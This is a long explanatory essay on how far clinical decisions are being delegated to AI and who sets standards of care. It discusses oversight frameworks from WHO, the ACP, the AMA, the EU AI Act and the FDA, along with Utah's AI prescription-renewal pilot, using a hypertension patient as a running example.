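# Loss of Human Control over Clinical Decisions and the Standards of Care Societies Set

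## What it means to hand a clinical decision to AI, and what a standard of care is

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in large collections of medical data and applies them to the care of individual patients. Some programs read X-rays and eye scans. Others predict which patients on a ward will get worse. The newest, large language models, write text and answer questions in ordinary language. Hospitals, insurers and states are letting these systems recommend care and, in some cases, decide it.

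Delegation means letting an AI system make all or part of a clinical decision that a clinician used to make. People disagree about how far it should go. Some hold that a clinician must make every clinical decision. Others would let AI decide within limits once it has been shown to work well. A third group cares most that public bodies, rather than software makers, set the rules of care. Much of the disagreement is about what a clinical decision consists of, because software usually takes over only part of one.

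### One prescription, step by step

High blood pressure is a convenient example because nearly half of US adults have it and the rules for treating it are public. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) gives the main rules. Suppose a 52-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a reading of 138/86. The goal for all adults is below 130/80. Her doctor has six things to do.

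1. Gather information. The doctor repeats the measurement, asks about medicines, family history and plans for pregnancy, and orders blood tests. The patient may measure her pressure at home as well, though the advice in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* is not to rely on smartwatches and other cuffless devices until they become more precise.
2. Estimate risk. The doctor enters her age, cholesterol, kidney function and a few other facts into PREVENT, the equation that the guideline's authors adopted in 2025, and gets her chance of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Say it is 4%.
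3. Weigh options. For a patient whose risk is under 7.5%, the guideline's authors recommend medication only if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail to bring the pressure below 130/80. The drugs differ too. ACE inhibitors can cause a cough and can harm a fetus; calcium channel blockers can make the ankles swell.
4. Choose. She tries diet and exercise until the spring, her pressure hardly moves, and the two of them settle on a low dose of a calcium channel blocker.
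5. Act. The doctor sends the prescription and a pharmacist fills it.
6. Follow up. A month later someone measures her pressure again, asks about her ankles, and raises the dose, changes the drug or stops it.

The 7.5% in the third step is a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a person or a system recommends or takes an action. A committee of specialists chose this one and published it. When a threshold is part of a commercial product, the company that sells it or the hospital that configures it chooses the number, and the doctor may never learn what it is.

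Software took over the second step of this decision long ago, since nobody works out a risk equation by hand. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that much of what companies sell as AI extends the same older statistics. A newer system can cover several steps at once. It can read the woman's record, calculate her risk, compare the drugs and draft a prescription, which leaves the doctor with the fourth and fifth steps. The doctor still chooses, but from what the software presents, and a mistake in reading the record carries through every later step unnoticed.

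Systems that would do all six are in development. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, has a programme to develop AI agents that autonomously adjust heart patients' appointments, medications, diet and exercise, with a second AI to monitor them once they are in use. ARPA-H has budgeted $62.7 million over four years and wants the result to be authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. ARPA-H has yet to show that anyone can meet this goal.

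### A ladder of delegation

Whether and when a clinician looks at the result is a separate question from how many steps the software performs. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | What the software does | When a clinician looks | The same patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Gives a score, warning or summary | While making the decision | The screen shows a ten-year risk of 4% and the doctor does the rest |
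| Review before action | Proposes a specific order | Before the order takes effect | The software drafts the prescription, and the pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor signs |
| Supervision after the fact | Issues the order itself | Afterwards, with the power to reverse it | The software raises the dose after two weeks of high home readings, and a doctor reads the log next morning |
| Autonomous action within limits | Issues orders inside bounds that people set beforehand | When the software refers a case, or at an audit | The software moves one drug between a lowest and a highest dose, and hands over any patient with an abnormal kidney test |

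The first arrangement is usually called clinical decision support. The second is clinician review, often called keeping a human in the loop. Here, autonomous clinical AI means the last two, in which the output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. Utah has allowed this for prescription renewals in a pilot.

Official vocabularies classify clinical AI differently, and the differences can mislead. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, maintains the codes that US clinicians use to bill for their work. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, sorts the AI used in that work into three kinds. Assistive software presents relevant data without producing a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software produces a score or an index that a clinician can use. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion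 by itself, and it comes in three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject. Level II software announces what it is about to do and leaves a reasonable opportunity to stop it. Level III software starts treatment and continues unless someone steps in, while doctors review its performance, typically over many interventions.

So a product can be "autonomous" for billing purposes and still do nothing until a doctor signs. The change from Level I to Level II is more important, because a doctor who is too busy to respond in effect refuses the recommendation at Level I but allows it at Level II.

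The FDA has outlined a possible scale of its own for devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper of August 18, 2026 is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA is taking comments until October 19. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the scale's four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The scale also rates how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) collects examples from the FDA paper. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high although it is only information. Innolitics, a consultancy that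 helps companies bring such devices to market, adds that the FDA would not consider an output less directive because it tells the patient to talk to a doctor.

The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the three existing risk classes for devices. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* identifies a wider gap in existing governance frameworks, which do not clearly define how human oversight should change as a system gains autonomy, or what level of review remains meaningful.

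None of these scales measures how capable a system is. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* explicitly distinguishes capability from delegated authority. A very capable program has little authority if a clinician must approve each of its actions, while a crude program can have a lot if nobody checks it.

### Control can go without a handover

All four arrangements assume that somebody decided to delegate, but clinicians can also lose control while keeping every formal power. For example, a triage tool may look for blood clots in the lungs on chest scans and move the suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool counts only as support because the radiologist still reads and signs every scan, yet a patient whose clot it missed waits behind everyone it flagged. If the hospital later stops guaranteeing that low-ranked scans are read,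 or read promptly, the tool's threshold determines whose scans a doctor reads and how soon, although nobody decided to delegate that choice.

Researchers recognise this arrangement as a distinct type. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and describe three broad ways in which clinicians and AI share work. The AI can assist or act as a second reader, propose something for a clinician to verify, or sort and allocate the cases. In some designs of the third kind, the AI passes a case to human experts only if it predicts that their judgement will add something, so clinicians cannot correct errors in the cases they never see.

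Warning systems create a similar blind spot. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which raises an alert when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a study that Abdelqader and colleagues cite, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at a large academic hospital, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Nurses and doctors could overrule any alert, but patients who triggered none were in danger if staff had begun to assume that no alert meant no sepsis. This habit is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, when one's own judgement would have been better.

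For this reason, many writers say that having a human somewhere in the process is not enough. Meaningful human control requires a person who understands the system's output well enough to judge it, has the time and authority to change it, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. A person can sign off on a decision without meeting any of these conditions.

### Machines that already act on patients

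Medicine accepted some autonomous machines decades before the current debate about AI. An automated external defibrillator, the kind kept in stations and gyms, reads the heart rhythm through two pads and allows a shock only if a shock can correct the rhythm. Fully automatic models deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button. An implanted defibrillator does the same from inside the chest within seconds, even if the patient is asleep. Newer insulin pumps read glucose from a sensor every few minutes and adjust the background dose, though most models still require the wearer to enter meals.

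Few people regard these devices as a loss of human control, for good reasons. Each has one narrow job. A clinician can quickly measure whether it worked, by checking for a restored heart rhythm or a glucose level back in range, and can read the device's memory afterwards to see what it did. The maker is also known. FDA rules, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), require every device manufacturer to register, list its products and report adverse events. The devices do make mistakes, such as when an implanted defibrillator shocks a heart that is merely beating fast, but a clinician can identify the error, reprogram the device and tell its maker.

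The blood-pressure prescription fits only part of this description. Anyone can measure the patient's pressure, and adjusting a dose within fixed limits looks much like what an insulin pump does. But no such measurement can check the software's judgment when it weighs a side effect such as a cough against the risk of a stroke, or asks whether she hopes to become pregnant. The benefit of treatment appears over ten years and across many patients, so a single case cannot show whether the software chose well. If the software relies on a language model that another company supplies and updates, there is also more than one answer to who made it.

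### Standards of care, and who answers for a decision

Even when software makes a clinical decision, someone has to define the standard of care, which is the level of care that patients in a society are entitled to expect. No single body sets it. Professional societies write guidelines, such as the one on blood pressure. Regulators license doctors and decide which drugs and devices may go on sale. Public and private insurers influence the standard by choosing what to pay for, and legislatures set minimum requirements. Courts rule on individual cases. The mix differs by country. In England, for example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence both writes guidelines and decides which new medicines the health service must fund.

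The standard of care changes over time, and a new formula can change it. When the US guideline committee replaced the Pooled Cohort Equation, a risk calculator, with PREVENT in 2025, some patients' estimated risk crossed the threshold for early medication even though their health had not changed. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether software makers could come to shift such thresholds, and through which channels.

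The legal standard of care is narrower. Courts use it to decide whether a clinician was negligent, and it is usually what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same circumstances. Courts treat guidelines as evidence of that standard, but seldom as conclusive. A doctor who prescribed for the 52-year-old at her first visit would have departed from the guideline but might still have acted reasonably if, for instance, the patient had already spent a year on diet and exercise.

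We need to distinguish three words here that people often use interchangeably. Suppose the software drafts a prescription for an ACE inhibitor for this patient, the doctor signs it, and someone then finds an old hospital letter recording that the same drug once made her throat swell dangerously.

Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, and in this case several parties shared it. The doctor had to check the prescription, the hospital had to choose and monitor the system, and the vendor, the company that develops or sells it, had to build one that reads old letters. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision and bear the consequences. The doctor may have to answer to the patient, an internal inquiry and a licensing board. Liability is the part of accountability that courts enforce, usually by ordering payment.

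A person with little power over an AI system can end up being held responsible for it. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a common pattern in which vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and hospitals point to the vendor's certifications, which leaves responsibility with the clinician, the licensed person whose name is on the order. They add that clinicians seldom have a say in buying the tools. Their paper is a practical guide for doctors and doesn't measure how often this happens.

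### How common clinical AI is now

The best-known US figure, that 81% of doctors use AI, comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% said they had brought at least one kind of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The remaining 9% of the 81% were unsure which kinds their practice offered. The answers are self-reported, and the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 between the last two surveys, so a little of the rise may come from the longer list.

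How doctors use AI matters more for delegation than how many use it. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. About 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarise patients' charts. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. Most of these uses are at the lower end of the ladder, though a doctor who decides from a chart summary does not see what it left out.

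A second measure is the number of AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, which the Congressional Research Service put at about 1,450 in June 2026, counting from the first in 1995. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports 1,614 by September, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. All but 61 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These counts don't show how many hospitals bought a device or switched it on. They also understate the amount of clinical AI in circulation, because the FDA cautions that its list is not exhaustive and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 keeps some decision support off it, including software that lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

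Both counts come with the statement that the agency appears to have authorised no device that uses generative AI, but this depends on what counts as such a device. Innolitics reports that on December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model holds the conversation and decisions follow a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision.

The number of billing codes for AI services has also grown, on a smaller scale. One code existed in 2021, and 43 have been accepted for the years 2021 to 2028, including for insulin dosing, according to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most codes for AI services start as temporary codes, meant to let doctors gather evidence on whether a service works.

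That evidence is thin where use is growing fastest. Of the 140 studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 dealt with reading scans and other diagnostic tests and only 11 with documents and administration. Another 26 looked at treatment decisions, such as our 52-year-old's prescription, and four of those measured what happened to patients in real care.

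## The view that a clinician must make every clinical decision

Many doctors' organisations, ethicists and health officials hold that software may inform a clinical decision but that a clinician must make it. On the ladder of delegation, this view permits decision support and clinician review before action. It rules out autonomous clinical AI, though some who hold it allow exceptions.

### The bodies that hold it

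The World Health Organization adopted this view in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health. The first of its six principles is protecting human autonomy. According to the text reproduced by ICTworks, AI could transfer decision-making power to machines, so "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Because this wording refers to humans rather than clinicians, it is also compatible with control by a health ministry or a hospital board.

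On January 18, 2024, WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which accept text, images and other data and can produce several kinds of output. WHO gave governments the main responsibility for setting standards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). WHO also warned that automation bias could lead professionals and patients to overlook errors or delegate improperly, according to CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*.

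The American College of Physicians (ACP), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, is more specific about doctors. Its leadership approved a position paper in April 2026 and released it on August 31 with the announcement *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) lists the paper's four positions in full. One is that AI should "respect and promote — not replace — physician-independent clinical judgment". According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the ACP makes an exception for autonomous AI if its use is rare, involves only simple, low-risk decisions, and always lets someone bring in a clinician. The ACP's previous policy paper, of June 4, 2024, limited AI to a supportive role.

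In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", in the words of *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The delegates applied this to insurers as well as clinics, opposing autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to cover treatment. They also want insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal, and they want the software audited regularly, including after any significant change to the model. In October the association followed with a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out several steps by itself.

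The ACP and the American Medical Association both represent doctors, who stand to lose income and status if software takes over their decisions. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence for the view, and the arguments for it matter more.

### Four arguments for it

#### Values as well as predictions

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, held that clinical judgement has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues accept that AI helps with diagnosis and with listing treatments, but argue that it cannot settle the third question because the answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances.

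The 52-year-old with high blood pressure shows why. Suppose a drug would reduce her ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 4% to 3%. One woman in her position would gladly take a pill every day for ten years to get that reduction, while another, who has had swollen ankles before, would not, though both may understand the numbers. A better equation could correct the 4%, but it could not determine how much the reduction should matter to either woman.

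This shows that somebody has to bring the patient's values to the prediction, but not that a clinician must, since the patient could weigh the numbers herself. Pellegrino answered that illness damages a person's freedom and ability to decide, so she needs help from someone committed to her good. That argument is more convincing for a frightened patient choosing between cancer treatments than for a woman who feels healthy and has a blood pressure of 138/86.

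#### Professional duties

A doctor entering medicine makes what Pellegrino called an act of profession, a public commitment to use specialised knowledge for the good of the sick. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that only a moral agent, someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and takes responsibility, can make this commitment. They hold that AI systems do none of these things and that more data would not change this.

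The practical part of the argument is about accountability and does not depend on a theory of consciousness. A licensing board can require a doctor to explain a prescription, order her to retrain, or revoke her license. It has no comparable power over a program. A regulator can take the product off the market and a court can make the vendor pay damages, but the vendor made no promise to this patient and has investors to satisfy. The ACP, by contrast, bases medicine's privilege of self-regulation on a duty that "puts patient care above self-interest". Doctors sometimes break that duty, but the patient can at least complain when they do.

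#### Trust

Patients tell doctors embarrassing facts and let them do dangerous things. People who hold this view say such trust makes sense only if it is placed in someone who has accepted an obligation and will answer for the result. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP's reasons are that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and clinician. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a chatbot that imitates attention can make a patient feel she has such a bond when nobody is committed to her.

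The ACP cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uneasy about AI in their care, but this is modest support for requiring a clinician to make every decision. Accounts of the paper differ on what the figure measures. Psychiatric Times describes discomfort with a doctor who relies on AI, and epocrates describes a fear that AI would worsen relationships with clinicians. Either way, people were giving an opinion about a future possibility, and their trust might change once they had used AI in their care.

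#### What the data leave out

A clinician may notice that the 52-year-old has lost weight, that she hesitates when asked whether she takes her tablets, or that she is nursing a dying husband and cannot manage another appointment. The software may have none of this information. Omeljančiuk and colleagues call the relevant skill phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which here means knowing when the usual protocol does not suit the patient.

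Researchers can test this argument, unlike those about duty and trust. If clinicians do catch what the data leave out, their corrections should improve the software's output more often than they worsen it, and experiments on reviewing clinicians give this mixed support. The argument also depends on doctors keeping their skills. The ACP treats deskilling, the loss of an ability from leaving it to a machine, as an ethical matter because patients are harmed when the software errs and the doctor can no longer tell. Trainees may also rely on AI before they have learned to reason without it, a related danger that Omeljančiuk and colleagues call never-skilling.

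### Meaningful human control

People who make these arguments call for meaningful human control, a term from arms control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013 in the debate over weapons that select their own targets. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it for autonomous systems in general with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts of the situation and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

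Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. An insulin pump could satisfy both if the patient and her doctor understand what it will do and its limits reflect what they want. So a person can accept meaningful human control and still reject the claim that a clinician must make every decision. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who build on the 2018 definition, adopt a stricter clinical version in which control has to take place in the conversation between clinician and patient. They set out five requirements, and most of the examples below are theirs.

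| Requirement | What a clinic has to arrange | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement comes first | A doctor can set aside any score, flag or draft | Staff treat a scan as normal because the software did not flag it |
| No forced automation | Rejecting an output takes no more effort than accepting it | The screen moves on after "accept" but asks for a written reason after "reject" |
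| Traceability and explanation | The doctor knows how the tool tends to fail, which patients its developers trained it on and what it assumes | A drug's predicted benefit assumes that the patient takes every dose, and the doctor does not know this |
| Openness with patients | The patient knows that AI contributed and what the alternatives are | A program records and summarises the visit, and nobody mentions it |
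| Authority over tools | The hospital decides which tools are available, and the doctor decides which of them to use for this patient | The hospital makes doctors use the same tool for every patient |

Several of the five requirements would cost money. A doctor who signs 60 drafted prescription renewals in half an hour has 30 seconds for each, too little to open the record and look for an old allergy. Reviewing them properly, at three minutes each, would take three hours. The ACP warns that hospitals should use the time AI saves for better conversations with patients, not for more appointments. Omeljančiuk and colleagues go further, holding that a hospital's demand for efficiency must give way when it undermines the clinician's ability to act as a moral agent. They do not estimate how many patients would wait longer as a result, and they acknowledge that only studies of real consultations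 can show whether the requirements work.

Clinics would need some things that do not exist yet. The ACP wants standard labels that summarise how a model works and how fairly it performs across groups of patients, but researchers still need to develop validated measures of fairness for them.

### How the view became law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, gives this view part of its legal force. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person who oversees the system must be able to:

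- understand its capacities and limitations;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26(2) also requires deployers, such as hospitals that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

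The Act does not, however, require a clinician to approve each output before it takes effect. Article 14 requires oversight that is commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context, which implies that some high-risk systems will have autonomy. For one use, remote biometric identification, the legislators did require at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they wrote no such rule for medicine. A system that adjusts a drug dose by itself could therefore comply with Article 14 if a trained person can understand it, stop it and reverse its adjustments.

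Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that the Act treats oversight mostly as a feature of the product. A program may have an override button in a hospital where overriding means extra tests, more time and a conversation with a manager. They also object that the clinician is responsible for oversight while depending on a system that other people designed and bought.

#### Which date applies to medical devices

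The EU AI Act's human-oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The regulation postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, to two different dates.

For medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, a year later than previously set. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. This definition covers most diagnostic and decision-support software. Some low-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk category.

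The December 2, 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which legislators classed as high-risk because of their purpose. These include software that prices health insurance, assesses eligibility for public health services or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The original date for these uses was August 2, 2026.

Members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. In March 2026, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. Negotiators dropped the proposal in May, but the content of the duty is still unsettled. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements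 no longer apply. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

Officials justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and guidance were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the postponement left them in place.

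### Objections and replies

#### Is responsibility fair without real influence?

If a clinician cannot see why the software recommended something and has 30 seconds to decide, it seems unfair to blame her for accepting it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede this. They borrow the term "responsibility choreography" for an arrangement in which clinicians keep all the accountability after losing the power to decide. They argue that it makes no sense to hold a clinician accountable for the consequences of a recommendation she cannot decline.

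People who hold this view would change the working arrangement rather than give up on the responsible clinician, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the patient. They note that medical teams have long shared responsibility, but each member can explain what he or she contributed, and the others can question it. Nobody can explain or question an opaque model's contribution in this way. It follows, though they seldom say so, that when a hospital does not give doctors the time, information and freedom they need, a doctor's signature should not count as a decision, and the blame should move to whoever set up the work that way. Who then pays is a legal question, on which the American Medical Association has made its own proposals.

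#### What if the software does better?

One objection from medical ethics is that doctors have no right to decide for its own sake. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (March 2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, contrasts patients' autonomy with doctors'. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or none, because it is her life. A doctor has discretion only because it helps her serve the patient, so society may justifiably limit that discretion if another method serves the patient better. The essay still defends doctors' discretion for now because the AI tools available at the time had serious limitations, which makes its defence provisional.

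Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer that proven accuracy creates a duty to consult a tool but not to defer to it, since a recommendation can be statistically accurate and still wrong for a particular patient. The Tübingen essay takes nearly the same position in practice, holding that a doctor may not ignore a tool that demonstrably helps but may depart from its advice with reasons. This answer is strong where patients want different things but weaker where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as a glucose level within range, because the right decision then depends mostly on accuracy.

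Pointing out that doctors make mistakes does little to settle the question either. Omeljančiuk and colleagues acknowledge that doctors get tired and can be biased, but argue that the same weaknesses persist when doctors use AI, as a readiness to accept its output. If so, these weaknesses count against unsupervised software and also against relying on a tired doctor to supervise it.

#### Does the argument from values cover routine refills?

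Suppose the 52-year-old has taken the same calcium channel blocker for two years, her blood pressure is normal and she wants to continue. She and her doctor weighed the stroke risk against the side effects when they chose the drug. Renewing the prescription seems only to carry out their decision, and Utah lets software do this sort of task in its pilot.

Defenders of the view can reply that a refill is routine only if nothing has changed, and that somebody has to check whether anything has. The patient's ankles may have begun to swell, another doctor may have prescribed a drug that interacts with this one, or she may have stopped taking the tablets and be too embarrassed to say so. The renewal may be the only time all year that a professional asks her about such changes.

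But software can ask about ankles and new medicines, and refer her to a doctor if an answer is worrying. The dispute then shifts from values to whether a questionnaire catches as many problems as a doctor does in the time doctors actually spend on refills. The ACP's exception for rare, low-risk and simple decisions allows such a test. Someone still has to decide which decisions are low-risk and simple, and that choice will affect far more patients than any one prescription.

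## The view that AI may decide within limits once it has proved itself

The American College of Physicians tolerates autonomous clinical AI as a rare exception, for simple and low-risk decisions. Several AI companies, some state officials and some physicians would instead let software act on patients without a clinician approving each case, provided that it first performs well under supervision and then stays within limits that people have set. The American Medical Association, whose delegates rejected AI as an autonomous decision-maker in June 2026, moved partway towards this view in October.

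### What waiting for a clinician costs

The case for this view starts from a shortage of doctors. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a US shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, Medical Economics (2026) reports, and new patients in major cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment. In Utah, about 22% of adults had no primary care provider in 2023, according to a May 6 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the state agency that oversees the pilot described below.

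Suppose the 52-year-old with high blood pressure moves to a rural county. Her prescription runs out, and the nearest practice can't see her for five weeks. If she finds no other prescriber, she stops taking a drug that works. People who hold this view consider those five weeks without treatment a harm caused by the rule that a clinician must approve every renewal.

The size of that harm is uncertain. The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year, but this covers every reason for missing doses, including forgetting. Matt Pavelle, co-chief executive of Doctronic, the company in the Utah pilot, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug, so automatic renewal could remove only part of the 30%.

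The argument that some decisions are routine depends on how clinicians make them now. The Utah office points out that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of most medicines without reaching the prescriber. Advocates conclude that software should be compared with this everyday practice rather than with a family doctor who has ample time. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because pharmacists talk to patients face to face and emergency doctors examine them.

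The last argument is that an AI's authority should depend on its measured performance, as it does for people. A senior doctor countersigns a trainee's orders at first, then stays on call, and eventually lets the trainee work alone. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI tools that increasingly function like clinicians. But the analogy is imperfect, because examiners who do not employ the trainee decide when she is ready, and her abilities do not change overnight, as an AI's can with a software update.

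Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, goes further, arguing that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. An internist objects in Blaze Media's *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026) that Emanuel relies largely on small observational studies and simulated cases. Utah's pilot depends only on the weaker claim that software can do one narrow task as safely as the clinicians who do it now.

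### The American Medical Association's four questions

On October 13, 2026, the American Medical Association published a governance framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur, in a summary for the National Law Review, quotes its central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework is not binding, but it gives health care providers four questions to answer. The renewal of the 52-year-old's calcium channel blocker shows what each involves.

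1. Function: what clinical function does the AI perform? The clinic defines the task, the intended use, the patients and the setting. Here the software would decide whether an adult with stable blood pressure may have another 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. Without so narrow a definition, a clinic could mistake evidence about one task for evidence about another.
2. Evidence and risk: what shows that the AI can do this, and what happens if it fails? The clinic examines performance, safety, clinical benefit, fit with its own patients and the remaining uncertainty. It demands more evidence where a failure would do more damage. A wrongly renewed blood-pressure tablet might make her faint, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner might cause a fatal bleed.
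3. Authority and oversight: what may the AI do, and under what conditions? The clinic sets the scope of action and the human or institutional oversight it requires. It might let the software renew the drug but never change the dose, and insist on a blood-pressure reading from the past month.
4. Accountability: who is responsible for the risks and outcomes? Responsibility depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A vendor that knew its software misread old allergy records, and told nobody, would carry more of it than a doctor who had no means of finding out.

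The association recommends revisiting the questions about evidence and authority often, so the software's authority can shrink as well as grow. If an update changed how the software reads a chart, the clinic might require the doctor's signature again until it had tested the new version.

The framework is in tension with the American Medical Association's June policies, which called for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. In October the association accepted that oversight may be institutional, which could mean that a hospital committee supervises the software and no doctor approves individual orders. The framework's four questions also set no upper limit on the authority that software might be given. However, according to the text reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the June resolution directed the association to study how autonomous and semiautonomous AI might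 be regulated and licensed. The framework looks like a first answer to that question.

The two positions are compatible if the June policies describe what AI may do today and the framework describes how that could change. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, seems to hold this view. He said that AI systems that practise medicine on their own "need to be held to very high standards", and that he did not think they could meet them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The concession in principle still matters, because it goes against doctors' financial interest in keeping these decisions.

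### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah put a version of this idea into practice before the association wrote it down. A 2024 state law lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI service. On January 6, 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved US programme in which AI legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

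The parties had signed the contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, for 12 months with one possible extension of up to 12 more. It is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and it carries signatures despite the word "draft". In it, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce three sets of rules:

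- the rules on unlawful conduct, which include the ban on practising without a license, when Doctronic's software renews a prescription;
- parts of the telehealth law, as long as the software follows an agreed procedure;
- the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

In the third promise, the state agrees not to use the power that licensing normally gives it to hold prescribers answerable for what they sign. The promise binds only the Division, so an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic must cover the state's losses from claims, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

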